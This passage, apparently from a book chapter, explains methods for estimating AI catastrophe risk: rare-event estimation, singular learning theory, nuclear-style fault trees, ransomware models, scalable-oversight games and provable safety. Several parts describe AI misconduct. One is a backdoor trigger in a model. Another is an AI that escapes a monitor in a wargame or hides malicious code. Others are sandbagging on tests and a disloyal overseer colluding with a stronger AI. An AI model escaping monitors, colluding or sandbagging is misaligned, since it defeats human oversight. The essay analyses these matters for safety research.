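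Researchers have compared two ways to estimate the probability of a rare output, using small language models. Importance sampling looks for inputs that cause the output, samples them far more often than they would naturally occur, and then corrects for the oversampling. For example, if an output has a natural probability of one in a million and the tester makes it appear in half the samples, each appearance is counted as two millionths of one. The average is then close to the true probability after a few hundred samples instead of many millions. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the scores that the network gives to possible outputs, and calculates from the tail how often the rare output would score highest. It can do this without any inputs that cause the rare output.

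Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods beat random sampling. But Wu and Hilton, who work at Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), argue that stronger guarantees need new methods, partly because importance sampling depends on finding inputs that cause failures. Suppose an AI misbehaves only when it is given the prime factors of a number too large for its makers to factor. The makers could not construct that input, although a more powerful computer might later do so. To find the danger, they would have to understand the network well enough to notice that it checks for the factors.

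Later papers have extended the sampling methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion by breaking a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If an output has to pass nine successive score levels, and one in ten samples that reach each level pass it, the output's probability is one in a billion. A tester can estimate each step from perhaps a thousand samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates the chance that an AI agent will do something rare when given one fixed input. With either method, testers must still decide which outputs and inputs to examine.

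ARC's most ambitious approach uses no samples. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) compare it to calculating the area under a curve with a formula instead of throwing darts at the graph. For example, suppose an artificial neuron adds 3 times one input to 4 times another, and each input independently follows a standard normal distribution. The sum is also normal, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²), or 5. If the neuron outputs the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise, its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. The chance of an output above 25 is about one in 3.5 million. A tester would need millions of random inputs to see one, but the calculation takes a few lines.

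After a network's first layer, the values no longer follow a normal distribution. The ARC algorithm therefore tracks cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution. The first cumulants are the averages, the second describe how the values vary together, and the higher ones describe departures from a normal distribution. The algorithm calculates how each layer changes the cumulants until it reaches the output. Tracking more of them gives a more accurate answer but takes more computing.

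Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks with a fixed number of layers and n neurons in each, the best version of the algorithm needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling to reach the same accuracy, provided the required accuracy is high enough. The theorem covers networks whose neurons apply polynomial functions. In experiments on more typical networks, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm was sometimes over 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage grew as the event became rarer. Developers could also use such estimates during training to make rare failures less likely, but Wu and colleagues demonstrated this only in simple settings.

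These networks were untrained and had random weights. The accuracy is an average over such networks, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular network with an unusual structure. Training creates structure, and a hidden trigger for bad behavior would be one example. The method would have to work on large trained networks before anyone could use it to assess existing AI systems.

It would also need an exact description of the inputs. Wu and colleagues suggest board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments, where such a description exists, but nobody has one for everything an AI might encounter in the world. Even a perfect estimate of how often an AI will try something harmful in a simulated power station would not give the chance of extinction, because that also depends on how well the simulation matches the world and on what people do next.

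### The geometry of training

Tests on data like the training data cannot distinguish two networks that agree on those data but behave differently elsewhere. If theorists could predict which network will result from training, they could reason about untested situations. Counting the parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, does not help them predict this. Levine notes that a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can fit any labels for n data points in d dimensions, so the ability to fit the data cannot explain why trained networks usually do well on new examples.

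Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, is a candidate for a physics of training. It begins with the number of settings of the parameters that work almost perfectly. Let K measure how far a network's predictions are from the truth, so that K is zero when they are exactly right. As the tolerance ε gets smaller, the share of settings with K below ε shrinks approximately as

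c ε^λ (ln(1/ε))^(m − 1)

where c is a constant, λ is called the learning coefficient and m its multiplicity. A smaller λ means that near-perfect settings are more plentiful.

A simple example is a network with two parameters, a and b, each between −1 and 1. In an ordinary, or "regular", case, only one setting is perfect and K rises around it like a bowl, for example K = a² + b². The settings with K below ε then form a circle with area πε, so λ is 1. In regular models, λ is half the number of parameters.

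Now suppose the network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the right answer is always zero. The average squared error is then proportional to a²b², so take K = a²b². The network is perfect whenever a or b is zero, whatever the other one is, so the perfect settings form a cross instead of a point. The area where K is below ε is

4√ε (1 + ln(1/√ε))

which makes λ equal to 1/2 and m equal to 2. The difference from the regular case becomes enormous as the tolerance shrinks.

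| Tolerance, ε | Share of settings within it when K = a² + b² | Share when K = a²b² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.008% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.00008% | 0.8% |

The effect of λ on learning is clearest for a Bayesian learner, which begins with a weight on every setting and increases the weight of those that predict the data well. Its free energy, F, is minus the logarithm of the probability that all the settings together, each counted by its initial weight, gave to the data. A low free energy means that the data were relatively unsurprising. For n examples, Watanabe proved that

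F = nS + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a remainder that stays bounded

Here S is the average surprise that remains even for someone who knows the truth. The second term comes from the settings the learner can't yet rule out. With n examples, it can rule out those whose K is much above 1/n. The remaining settings had an initial share of about n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that share is λ ln n. In the regular case this term is half the number of parameters times ln n, which is the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard statistical rule, as *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) points out. The average error on new examples from the same source is about λ/n, so a smaller λ also means better predictions.

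The formula also works for separate regions of parameter space, each with its own λ, and the region with the lowest free energy gets the most weight. Suppose one solution is exact and has a λ of 20, while a cruder one has a λ of 10 but an extra loss of 0.01 per example. Leaving aside the smaller terms, the cruder solution has the lower free energy while 0.01n is less than 10 ln n. At about 9,100 examples, the exact solution's free energy becomes lower, and the learner switches to it. If a theory predicted such switches in real AI systems, developers could know in advance that a new kind of behavior was about to appear.

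Researchers cannot calculate λ by hand for a large network, but they can estimate it near the solution that training has reached. This estimate is called the local learning coefficient. To get it, they add noise to gradient descent, the usual training method, and measure how much the error rises as the parameters move around. The estimate sometimes jumps during training, apparently when the network forms a new internal structure. Levine describes this work as preliminary and mostly limited to fairly small networks, though related methods have found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with a billion parameters.

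### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Watanabe's theorem is about a Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible setting at once. Gradient descent starts from one setting and repeatedly moves it a little in the direction that reduces the error. Both can learn the right answer but end at different settings, even when K = a²b². If gradient descent starts at a = 0.9 and b = 0.3 and takes very small steps, a² − b² stays constant, so b falls to zero while a stops at about 0.85. A Bayesian learner would gradually put more of its weight near the center of the cross, where a and b are both zero.

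Real training differs from this example because it estimates the error from small, noisy batches of data. The noise might move the parameters toward the settings that a Bayesian learner would favor, and mathematicians have derived gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian rule. However, *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), which proposed the local measure, acknowledges that the evidence for the original Bayesian coefficient is significantly stronger. Researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) still describes its link to the stages of ordinary training as a conjecture.

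Levine proposes starting with networks simple enough to solve exactly. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Starting from small weights, such a network learns the strongest pattern in the data first, then the next strongest, and so on, so its error falls in steps. Mathematicians could check whether a version of λ rises as the error falls. They would first have to define that version, because the usual definition applies only where no small change to the weights reduces the error, and training pauses at points where some small changes still would.

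Even a proof that gradient descent favors solutions with a small λ would leave the main safety question open, because the theory doesn't guarantee that such a solution does what its makers intended. A shortcut may well be simpler than the intended behavior, as "move right" seems simpler than "go to the coin". To address safety, the theory would have to predict what the selected network does in conditions unlike its training. To address extinction risk, it would also have to predict whether the network would seek control if it had the chance.

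Levine uses a one-dimensional coin game as a small test of how far such a prediction can go. In a fixed share of training episodes, the coin moves to a random place. The problem is to calculate the probability that a trained network heads right when the coin is elsewhere. Mathematicians have solved this for linear policies, in which the decision depends on a weighted sum of the inputs. The answer depends on how the game represents the coin's position to the network, and not on the random starting weights. The problem is unsolved for an ordinary two-layer network, even with only two hidden neurons, while the largest AI systems have trillions of parameters.

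## Can nuclear-style risk assessment put a number on AI catastrophe?

In the early 1970s, American companies were building dozens of large nuclear power stations, but there had been too few serious accidents to estimate how often one would happen. Engineers had seen plenty of smaller failures, such as pumps that didn't start and valves that stuck. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of a rare accident from the chances of the smaller failures that could lead to it. Several groups now want to apply this method to AI, where there are not yet any catastrophes to count.

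### Fault trees and event trees

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, usually known as WASH-1400. About 60 people under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to 100 reactors.

An event tree starts with something going wrong and traces what could happen next. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks. If the emergency cooling also fails, the core melts, and if the containment building fails too, radioactivity escapes. Multiplying the frequency of the first failure by the probability of each later one gives the frequency of that accident. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, the emergency cooling fails one time in 100 and the containment fails one time in 10, a release happens once in a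 million reactor-years.

Emergency cooling is rarely needed in a real emergency, so engineers calculate its chance of failing with a fault tree, which works backward from a failure to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and the engineers multiply their probabilities. An OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own, and the chance of failure is 1 minus the chance that none occurs. Suppose the cooling fails if the pump does not start (0.4%), if a valve sticks (0.5%), or if the main and backup power supplies both fail (3% each). Both power supplies fail together 0.09% of the time, and the cooling as a whole fails just under 1% of the time.

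Rasmussen's team took failure rates from the records of nuclear and other industrial plants, and used judgment where the records had too little data. They put the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and expected most meltdowns to kill few people or none. They calculated that with 100 reactors running, an accident would kill 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, roughly as often as a meteorite would.

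### Failures with a common cause

Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if each one takes account of what has already failed. Suppose a plant has three safeguards, each of which fails one time in 100. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a million. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables all three, such as a flood, they fail together about one time in 1,000. Adding another safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help, and the same is true of AI monitors that share a blind spot.

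A fire at the Browns Ferry power station in Alabama in March 1975 showed how one accident can disable several safety systems at once. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the material around some cables. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and knocked out the emergency cooling of one reactor. The plant had several cooling systems, but their cables ran close together.

For some combinations of failures, WASH-1400 dealt with dependence by calculating the probability twice, once as if the parts were completely independent and once as if they were completely dependent, and taking the geometric mean. For the three safeguards, the two results are one in a million and one in 100, so the mean is one in 10,000. This method doesn't measure how dependent the parts are, and in the example its result is still ten times too low.

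### The review and the record

In 1978 a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the Reactor Safety Study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator. The group approved of fault trees and event trees and wanted the regulator to use them more. But it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it thought the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. Its reasons included poor data and the way the study handled failures that share a cause. In January 1979 the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and stopped treating the estimate of overall risk as reliable, but it did not reject the method.

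Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Very little radioactivity escaped. Nobody could vouch for WASH-1400's estimate of the total risk, but the report had correctly concluded that small leaks and human mistakes were more likely to cause a meltdown than the break of a very large pipe, the accident that had most concerned regulators.

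Reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so WASH-1400's estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years implies about one meltdown so far. There have been three major accidents with meltdowns: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the estimate were right for all reactors, three or more would happen by chance about 8% of the time. The true rate could plausibly be anything from slightly below the estimate to nearly nine times as high. The comparison is also rough because WASH-1400 did not cover Chernobyl's design. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami disabled the backup power and three reactors melted down. Counting those meltdowns as independent accidents would raise the total from three to five and make the estimate look worse.

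So the estimate was probably too low, but not absurdly so. Finding that out took decades of operating hundreds of reactors, and nobody could check an estimate of the risk of human extinction this way.

### Adapting the method to AI

An engineer can model a power grid as generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that nobody can divide a neural network into parts like these. Unlike a valve, an AI system may also find ways around a safeguard that its designers never considered. They compare assessing an AI system to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while it runs.

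The version adapted for AI starts with what a system can do, what it knows, what its surroundings allow it to do, and which parts of society it could affect. Assessors trace pathways forward from the system's abilities and backward from possible harms. They then place each pathway in broad bands of likelihood and severity, because there are no failure records to support exact probabilities.

Broad probability bands avoid false precision, but multiplying them soon produces very wide ranges. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest multiplying the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone then misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. If each is between 1% and 10%, the result is between one in a million and one in 1,000.

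Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), working with the French nonprofit SaferAI, aim for more exact numbers in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They choose scenarios, break each into steps, and estimate the risk without AI. Next they choose tests of AI ability and ask experts how an AI with a given score would change each step. Finally, they combine the answers by random sampling to get a range of outcomes.

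### A ransomware gang, step by step

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, gangs of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies through unpatched software, copy their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. The following estimates assume that AI gives the gangs no real help.

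| Quantity | Most likely value | Low to high |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs of this kind | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance of getting in | 60% | 25% to 90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20% to 90% |
| Gaining an administrator's powers | 70% | 25% to 90% |
| Exploring the network | 85% | 70% to 95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50% to 80% |
| Gathering data | 90% | 75% to 95% |
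| Staying in contact with the malware | 90% | 80% to 100% |
| Copying the data out | 85% | 70% to 90% |
| Encrypting the files | 80% | 60% to 90% |
| Getting the victim to pay | 30% | 15% to 50% |

Multiplying the most likely values gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds technically and a 1.9% chance that the victim also pays. With 2,000 attempts a year, that comes to about 38 paid ransoms.

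The number of gangs comes from a chain of assumptions. It starts with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who rent ransomware from its makers. This figure is based mainly on the size of LockBit, a ransomware operation that police disrupted in 2024. About a third of the affiliates are assumed to be gangs of the right size. Of these, 40% attack smaller companies, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those get in through unpatched software, which leaves about ten. Other sources cited in the paper found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, though not all of those involved encryption. Using such a figure in place of the 40% for theft and encryption would roughly double the number of gangs.

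Murray and colleagues estimated the gang's yearly number of attempts in three ways. They got 150 from the gang's working time, 350 from reports of successful attacks, and 400 from the income needed to keep the gang together. They settled on 200.

Setting every value in the table to its low end gives one ransom in about 80 years, and setting them all to their high ends gives about 4,300 a year. Such extremes are very unlikely if the errors are independent, but less so if the same people made all the estimates and shared a mistaken picture of how gangs work.

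To estimate the effect of AI, nine cybersecurity experts judged how the numbers in the table would change if an AI could reliably do hacking tasks of increasing difficulty. This took so long that, for the other eight kinds of attack, Murray and colleagues had an AI model play five different experts instead. When they tested both methods on the ransomware gang, the human experts sometimes predicted an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. The AI of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

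Cybercrime is an easy case because gangs attack thousands of companies a year and some gangs get caught. Murray and colleagues believe the method would also work for loss of control, but acknowledge that it has no baseline risk "without AI" to start from. Nobody has a record of how often AI systems try to escape or how often people notice in time.

They also give no figure for total risk. They assume that any route they left out has no chance of success, which simplifies the calculation but makes the result too low. They recommend modeling very rare, very large disasters separately. They also warn that if an AI system deliberately did badly on tests, all their models would underestimate the risk at once. A flood at a reactor can disable several safeguards, but it doesn't falsify the records engineers used to estimate the chance of a flood.

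### Networks of causes

A Bayesian network can represent some of this dependence. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each effect given its causes. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of two steps 90% of the time, while the others succeed at each 10% of the time. Each step then succeeds half the time on average, and multiplying the averages gives a 25% chance of completing both. A network that includes skill gives the right answer, 41%. It can also be used to update these probabilities when there is new evidence. After an attacker completes the first step, the chance that they are skilled rises from 50% to 90%, and their chance of completing the second step rises from 50% to 82%.

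SaferAI's models are simple Bayesian networks that leave out many possible dependencies. Jackson and colleagues compare them with a proposal that some of the same researchers made in an earlier paper. That proposal uses a network to represent everything that determines whether a threat crosses a limit set by a government, including the strength of the defenses, rather than following one attack in detail. Crossing the limit could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

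The network needs many more numbers. An effect with ten yes-or-no causes requires a separate probability for each of the 1,024 combinations of those causes. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they don't easily represent an attacker and a defender who respond to each other. Many routes to losing control of AI would involve such loops, such as companies relying more on AI because their competitors do.

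### Pricing disasters that have never happened

A tree or network can only contain events that somebody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. To move disasters from the third group into the second, they propose that some teams write detailed stories of disasters while separate teams of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each.

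American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 a government program asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The request specified the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model. If N(t) disasters happen in t years and the losses are Z₁, Z₂ and so on, the total loss is

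X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

In the simplest model, disasters arrive at random at a steady rate, and the size of each loss is independent of the others. The average yearly loss is the average number of disasters per year multiplied by the average loss per disaster. Suppose AI has caused two accidents a year costing $10 million each, or $20 million a year. Now suppose underwriters estimate that an unprecedented attack on the power grid would cost $50 billion and happen once in 200 years. That adds $250 million a year, so a calculation from past accidents alone would miss over 90% of the expected loss.

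The result depends heavily on the "once in 200 years" estimate, and a vivid story may make the event seem more frequent than it is, which is one reason to keep the writers and the underwriters separate. The insurance model also fits extinction badly, because it adds up losses from disasters that can recur, and extinction can happen only once. The useful quantity for extinction would be its yearly probability, but underwriters have no better data on that than anyone else.

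### What 22 experts left open

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the results of a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance. The participants did not agree on which kind of model suits which risk, or on how detailed a model should be. A more detailed model has more quantities to estimate, and going from five quantities to ten raises the number of pairs that might be correlated from 10 to 45. Most models assume the quantities are uncorrelated, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

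Another open question is whether the models cover enough scenarios. A model that includes only some scenarios gives a lower bound on the total risk, but a regulator needs an upper bound to decide whether a system is safe enough. Cybersecurity at least has a widely used list of the steps in an attack, while there is nothing comparable for loss of control.

Nobody knows how to check such a model, either. Insurers can compare flood models with floods, but a model of AI catastrophe is meant to prevent the event that would test it. The participants suggested checking parts of the model instead, for example by running an experiment to measure how much an AI helps novice hackers. They also suggested testing which inputs change the result most, though a model can pass such tests and still be wrong.

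Using AI models as experts saves time, but it means relying on AI to judge the danger from AI. The participants also left open who should build the models and who should check them, though an organization that sells services to a developer should not later audit that developer. They discussed legal protection for companies that disclose a danger before anyone can fix it.

There was more agreement that the field needs several models instead of one. Two models may give different estimates of the total damage but both predict that one precaution would prevent more of it than another, which may be enough to choose between the precautions. But as with the safety arguments for colliders, agreement between models is strong evidence only if their builders worked independently.

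### Can weaker AI oversee stronger AI?

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-authored, instead uses games to measure how well a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. People could use a trusted AI to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use that one to oversee a still stronger one, and so on. The researchers wanted to know how likely oversight is to succeed at every step.

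They borrowed the Elo ratings that chess players use. If the AI under supervision has a rating D points higher than the overseer's in a particular game, the overseer wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^(D/400))

They measured how a model's rating in each of four games rose with its general ability, as rated on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They then calculated the overseer's chance of success when the final AI was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, with the number of intermediate steps chosen to maximize that chance.

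| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers discuss and vote to find the killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge reads two debaters' arguments and picks the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector looks for a hidden malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a five-month simulation | 9.4% |

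Intermediate steps help only if the game favors the overseer. If neither side has an advantage at equal ability, one step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 24% of the time individually, but both succeed only 6% of the time. If the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, the single step succeeds half the time, and the two smaller steps both succeed 58% of the time.

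Engels and colleagues say that more realistic games could provide an estimate of the Compton constant, Tegmark's name for the chance that people lose control of very powerful AI, but they do not give one. Tegmark has publicly put it above 90%. The paper's closest support for that figure is that oversight fails 90.6% of the time in Wargames and 90% of the time in Backdoor Code.

These failure rates depend on a 400-point gap, and nobody knows how large the gap would be in practice. A smaller gap would generally make oversight easier and a larger one harder. Every step must succeed, and multiplying their success rates also assumes that what happens in one step doesn't otherwise affect the next. That assumption could fail if, for example, an overseer that was already secretly disloyal helped the next AI deceive people.

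The games are also much simpler than real oversight. In Debate, a judge who guessed would be right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing. In Wargames, a third AI narrates and decides whether the AI has escaped. More capable AIs escaped no more often than less capable ones, so the low success rate may have more to do with the narrator and the rules than with the difficulty of overseeing a more capable AI. In Backdoor Code, more capable AIs wrote more malicious changes that worked, but were no better at hiding them.

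The most important assumption is that the AI tries to escape, since in Wargames the researchers told it to. The 90% failure rate therefore applies only when an AI tries. If there were a one in ten chance that a real AI would try, and nothing else could stop it, the risk of losing control would be about 9%. The results are evidence that one plan for controlling AI is weak, but they don't support putting the overall risk of losing control above 90%.

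The paper also covers the case where the risk recurs with each new generation of AI. If each generation carries a probability p of permanent loss of control, and a new one arrives every τ years, the chance of still being in control after t years is (1 − p)^(t/τ). With a new generation every year, that chance falls to one half after about 6.6 years if p is 10%, and after about 693 years if p is 0.1%.

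### Estimates from survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne take the opposite approach and list the ways humanity might survive. Scientific obstacles might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research that would make it so. If AI does become that powerful, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might be able to detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of each one's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed.

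If each of the four stories has a 50% chance of failing, the result is about 6%. If each has a 90% chance, it is about 66%. Oversight is only one of the four, so even if it had a 90% chance of failing and the others 50%, the result would be about 11%, far below Tegmark's figure for loss of control.

Each probability is supposed to be conditional on the earlier stories having failed, which is easy to forget. Intense competition between companies and countries could prevent a ban, leave too little time to give AI safe goals, and discourage anyone from switching a system off. These failures would then have a common cause, like the flood that disables three safeguards. If all four stories always failed together, and did so half the time, the risk would be 50% instead of 6%.

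The list of stories shows where two people disagree. Someone who expects a scientific barrier and someone who trusts oversight may reach the same total for different reasons, and different evidence would change their minds. But the probabilities are still judgments, and multiplying them does not make them more reliable.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

In 1999, NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, probably because its software registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as a landing and shut off the engines too early. The sensors detected a real jolt, and the software followed its requirements. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that many accidents, like this one, come from interactions between parts that each work as intended, so a fault tree built from the failures of individual parts will miss them. Her theory of accidents is STAMP, and the method based on it is STPA, or system-theoretic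 process analysis.

An analyst using STPA draws a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. For each control action, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to leave it out, to take it at all, to take it too early or late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. For example, failing to order an AI agent to halt is dangerous if the agent is misbehaving, but giving the order could also be dangerous if the agent is halfway through replacing a company's security software. The analyst then looks for reasons the person in charge might give the wrong order, such as a monitor that reports only completed tasks.

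*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to AI. It objects that an event tree needs a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. Suppose an AI makes fewer and fewer mistakes, so the people who check its work spend less time on each case. Managers then cut the number of checkers and give the AI harder tasks. Eventually nobody could catch a serious mistake, even though everyone has acted reasonably and nothing has failed. For cases like this, in which ordinary variations in how people work add up to a danger, the paper uses a second method, called the functional resonance analysis method.

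Neither method produces a probability. This avoids false precision but makes it hard to compare dangers or decide how much a precaution is worth. Murray and colleagues reply that people can check explicit numbers. If a model predicts that AI will make cybercrime ten times as costly and the cost doesn't change, people know there is a mistake to look for. A prediction that costs will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. In a small experiment, they also gave an expert reviewer twelve probabilities, three of them deliberately falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three false ones.

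An audit of the ransomware model, for example, reveals an inconsistency. Two of the three calculations behind its 200 attempts a year use a technical success rate of about 10%, but the steps in the table imply 6.4%. With the lower rate, those two calculations would give about 550 and 625 attempts instead of 350 and 400. A reader can find this only because the paper gives every number and the reason for it.

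But an audit can only check the numbers and pathways in the model, so it would have missed a kind of attack that nobody had included. For AI catastrophe, it therefore makes sense to use STPA to look for pathways and to attach numbers where there is evidence for them. A total probability of extinction would need numbers for every important pathway, and opinion is the only source for most of them.

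### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how to meet those duties. The Code covers four kinds of large-scale risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Companies that sign it commit to modeling these risks with methods that are at least "state of the art", and to estimating how likely and how severe the harm is. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not specify which methods are state of the art, and that experts disagree about this. The Code also lets companies express their estimates as categories such as "moderate" instead of numbers, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that general risk management standards also accept estimates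 in words.

Even a company that gives a risk number can choose what that number refers to. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the same system can look safe or dangerous depending on whether the number is for one conversation or a whole year of use. The paper suggests using the upper end of the plausible range of risk estimates where caution matters, so that more uncertainty raises the reported risk.

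A 2025 California law requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and report on catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of contributing to an event that causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This threshold is far below human extinction, so a company could describe its precautions against catastrophe in detail without estimating the risk of extinction.

Probability estimates may be the wrong tool for outcomes that nobody should accept at any probability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends combining probabilities for most risks with deterministic guarantees against the worst ones. Developers would have to show that the worst outcomes cannot happen, not just that they are unlikely.

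## Could safety be proved instead of estimated?

A developer who must show that a disaster cannot happen, not just that it is unlikely, needs a proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that the most dangerous AI systems should come with such a proof, or at least a reliable upper bound on the chance of harm. They think tests alone cannot justify enough confidence. For example, testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

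### A model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes what could happen after anything the AI might do. A safety specification lists the outcomes that must not happen. A verifier then looks for a proof that, if the world model is right, a proposed action cannot lead to any of those outcomes.

Suppose an AI is driving a car at 20 meters per second toward an obstacle. According to the world model, the brakes respond within half a second and then slow the car by at least 5 meters per second every second. The specification requires the car to stay at least 2 meters from any obstacle. The verifier calculates that the car travels at most 10 meters before the brakes respond and at most 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 meters while braking. So if the obstacle is at least 52 meters away, the car can stop in time. This holds for every combination of response time and braking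 force within those limits, and no number of test drives could cover them all.

The AI can remain a black box because the verifier only has to check the actions the AI proposes. The AI can act only through the verifier. When the verifier finds no proof, a simpler backup controller takes over, since just switching off the controls could be dangerous, as in a moving car.

On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 2 meters per second every second, and it would need 110 meters to stop. The proof would still be valid, but its assumption about braking would be false. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens. The monitor might not detect the ice until the car braked, which could be too late.

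They grade each part of a system by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest grades | Highest grades |
|---|---|---|
| World model | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Rules that provably follow from physics, or no model at all because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | None, or people's general impressions of the system | A complete formal account of everything people might want |
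| Verifier | No guarantee, or improvised tests | A proven bound on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A guarantee that holds only in the limit, like the one Resolution hopes to prove for training, fits their definition but ranks below a bound that holds after a known amount of computing.

One advantage of a specification over a goal is that it can be satisfied completely. An AI told to keep a reservoir below 10 meters has no reason to drain it further once the level is low enough, whereas one told to keep it as low as possible can always drain a little more. But the requirement still has to be the right one. Engineers can write down what a car must avoid, but "never give harmful advice" is much harder to formalize, because whether advice is harmful depends on what people do with it. Requiring a chatbot never to give advice that it believes to be harmful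 would avoid this difficulty, but then someone has to find out what the chatbot believes. Any gap in the specification matters for humanity's survival because, as in Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, a powerful system might satisfy the wording while defeating its purpose.

### The "only path"

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already made the stronger claim that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly every mental task. However intelligent a system becomes, it cannot prove a false statement or do what is provably impossible. Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI they did not trust.

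Tegmark and Omohundro want to build this check into machines. Software would carry a proof that it meets its specification, and chips would not run software without one. They apply the idea to terrorists who use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. With provable safety at every stage, the design program would not produce the virus, the chips would not run an unapproved program that could produce it, the DNA machine would not make it, and the drones would not take off. They expect the most powerful approved systems to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. AI would discover useful methods and rewrite them as code with proofs.

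Proof is almost by definition the only path to a guarantee, but the guarantee covers only what is in the specification and the world model. Tegmark and Omohundro also think that if a system has no proof of safety, hostile AI will very likely find a weakness in it. That is a sensible working assumption for a security engineer, though a system can be safe without anyone being able to prove it. Their plan also depends on global standards for powerful hardware, and a manufacturer who left out the check could supply anyone who wanted to avoid it.

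### What undecidability rules out

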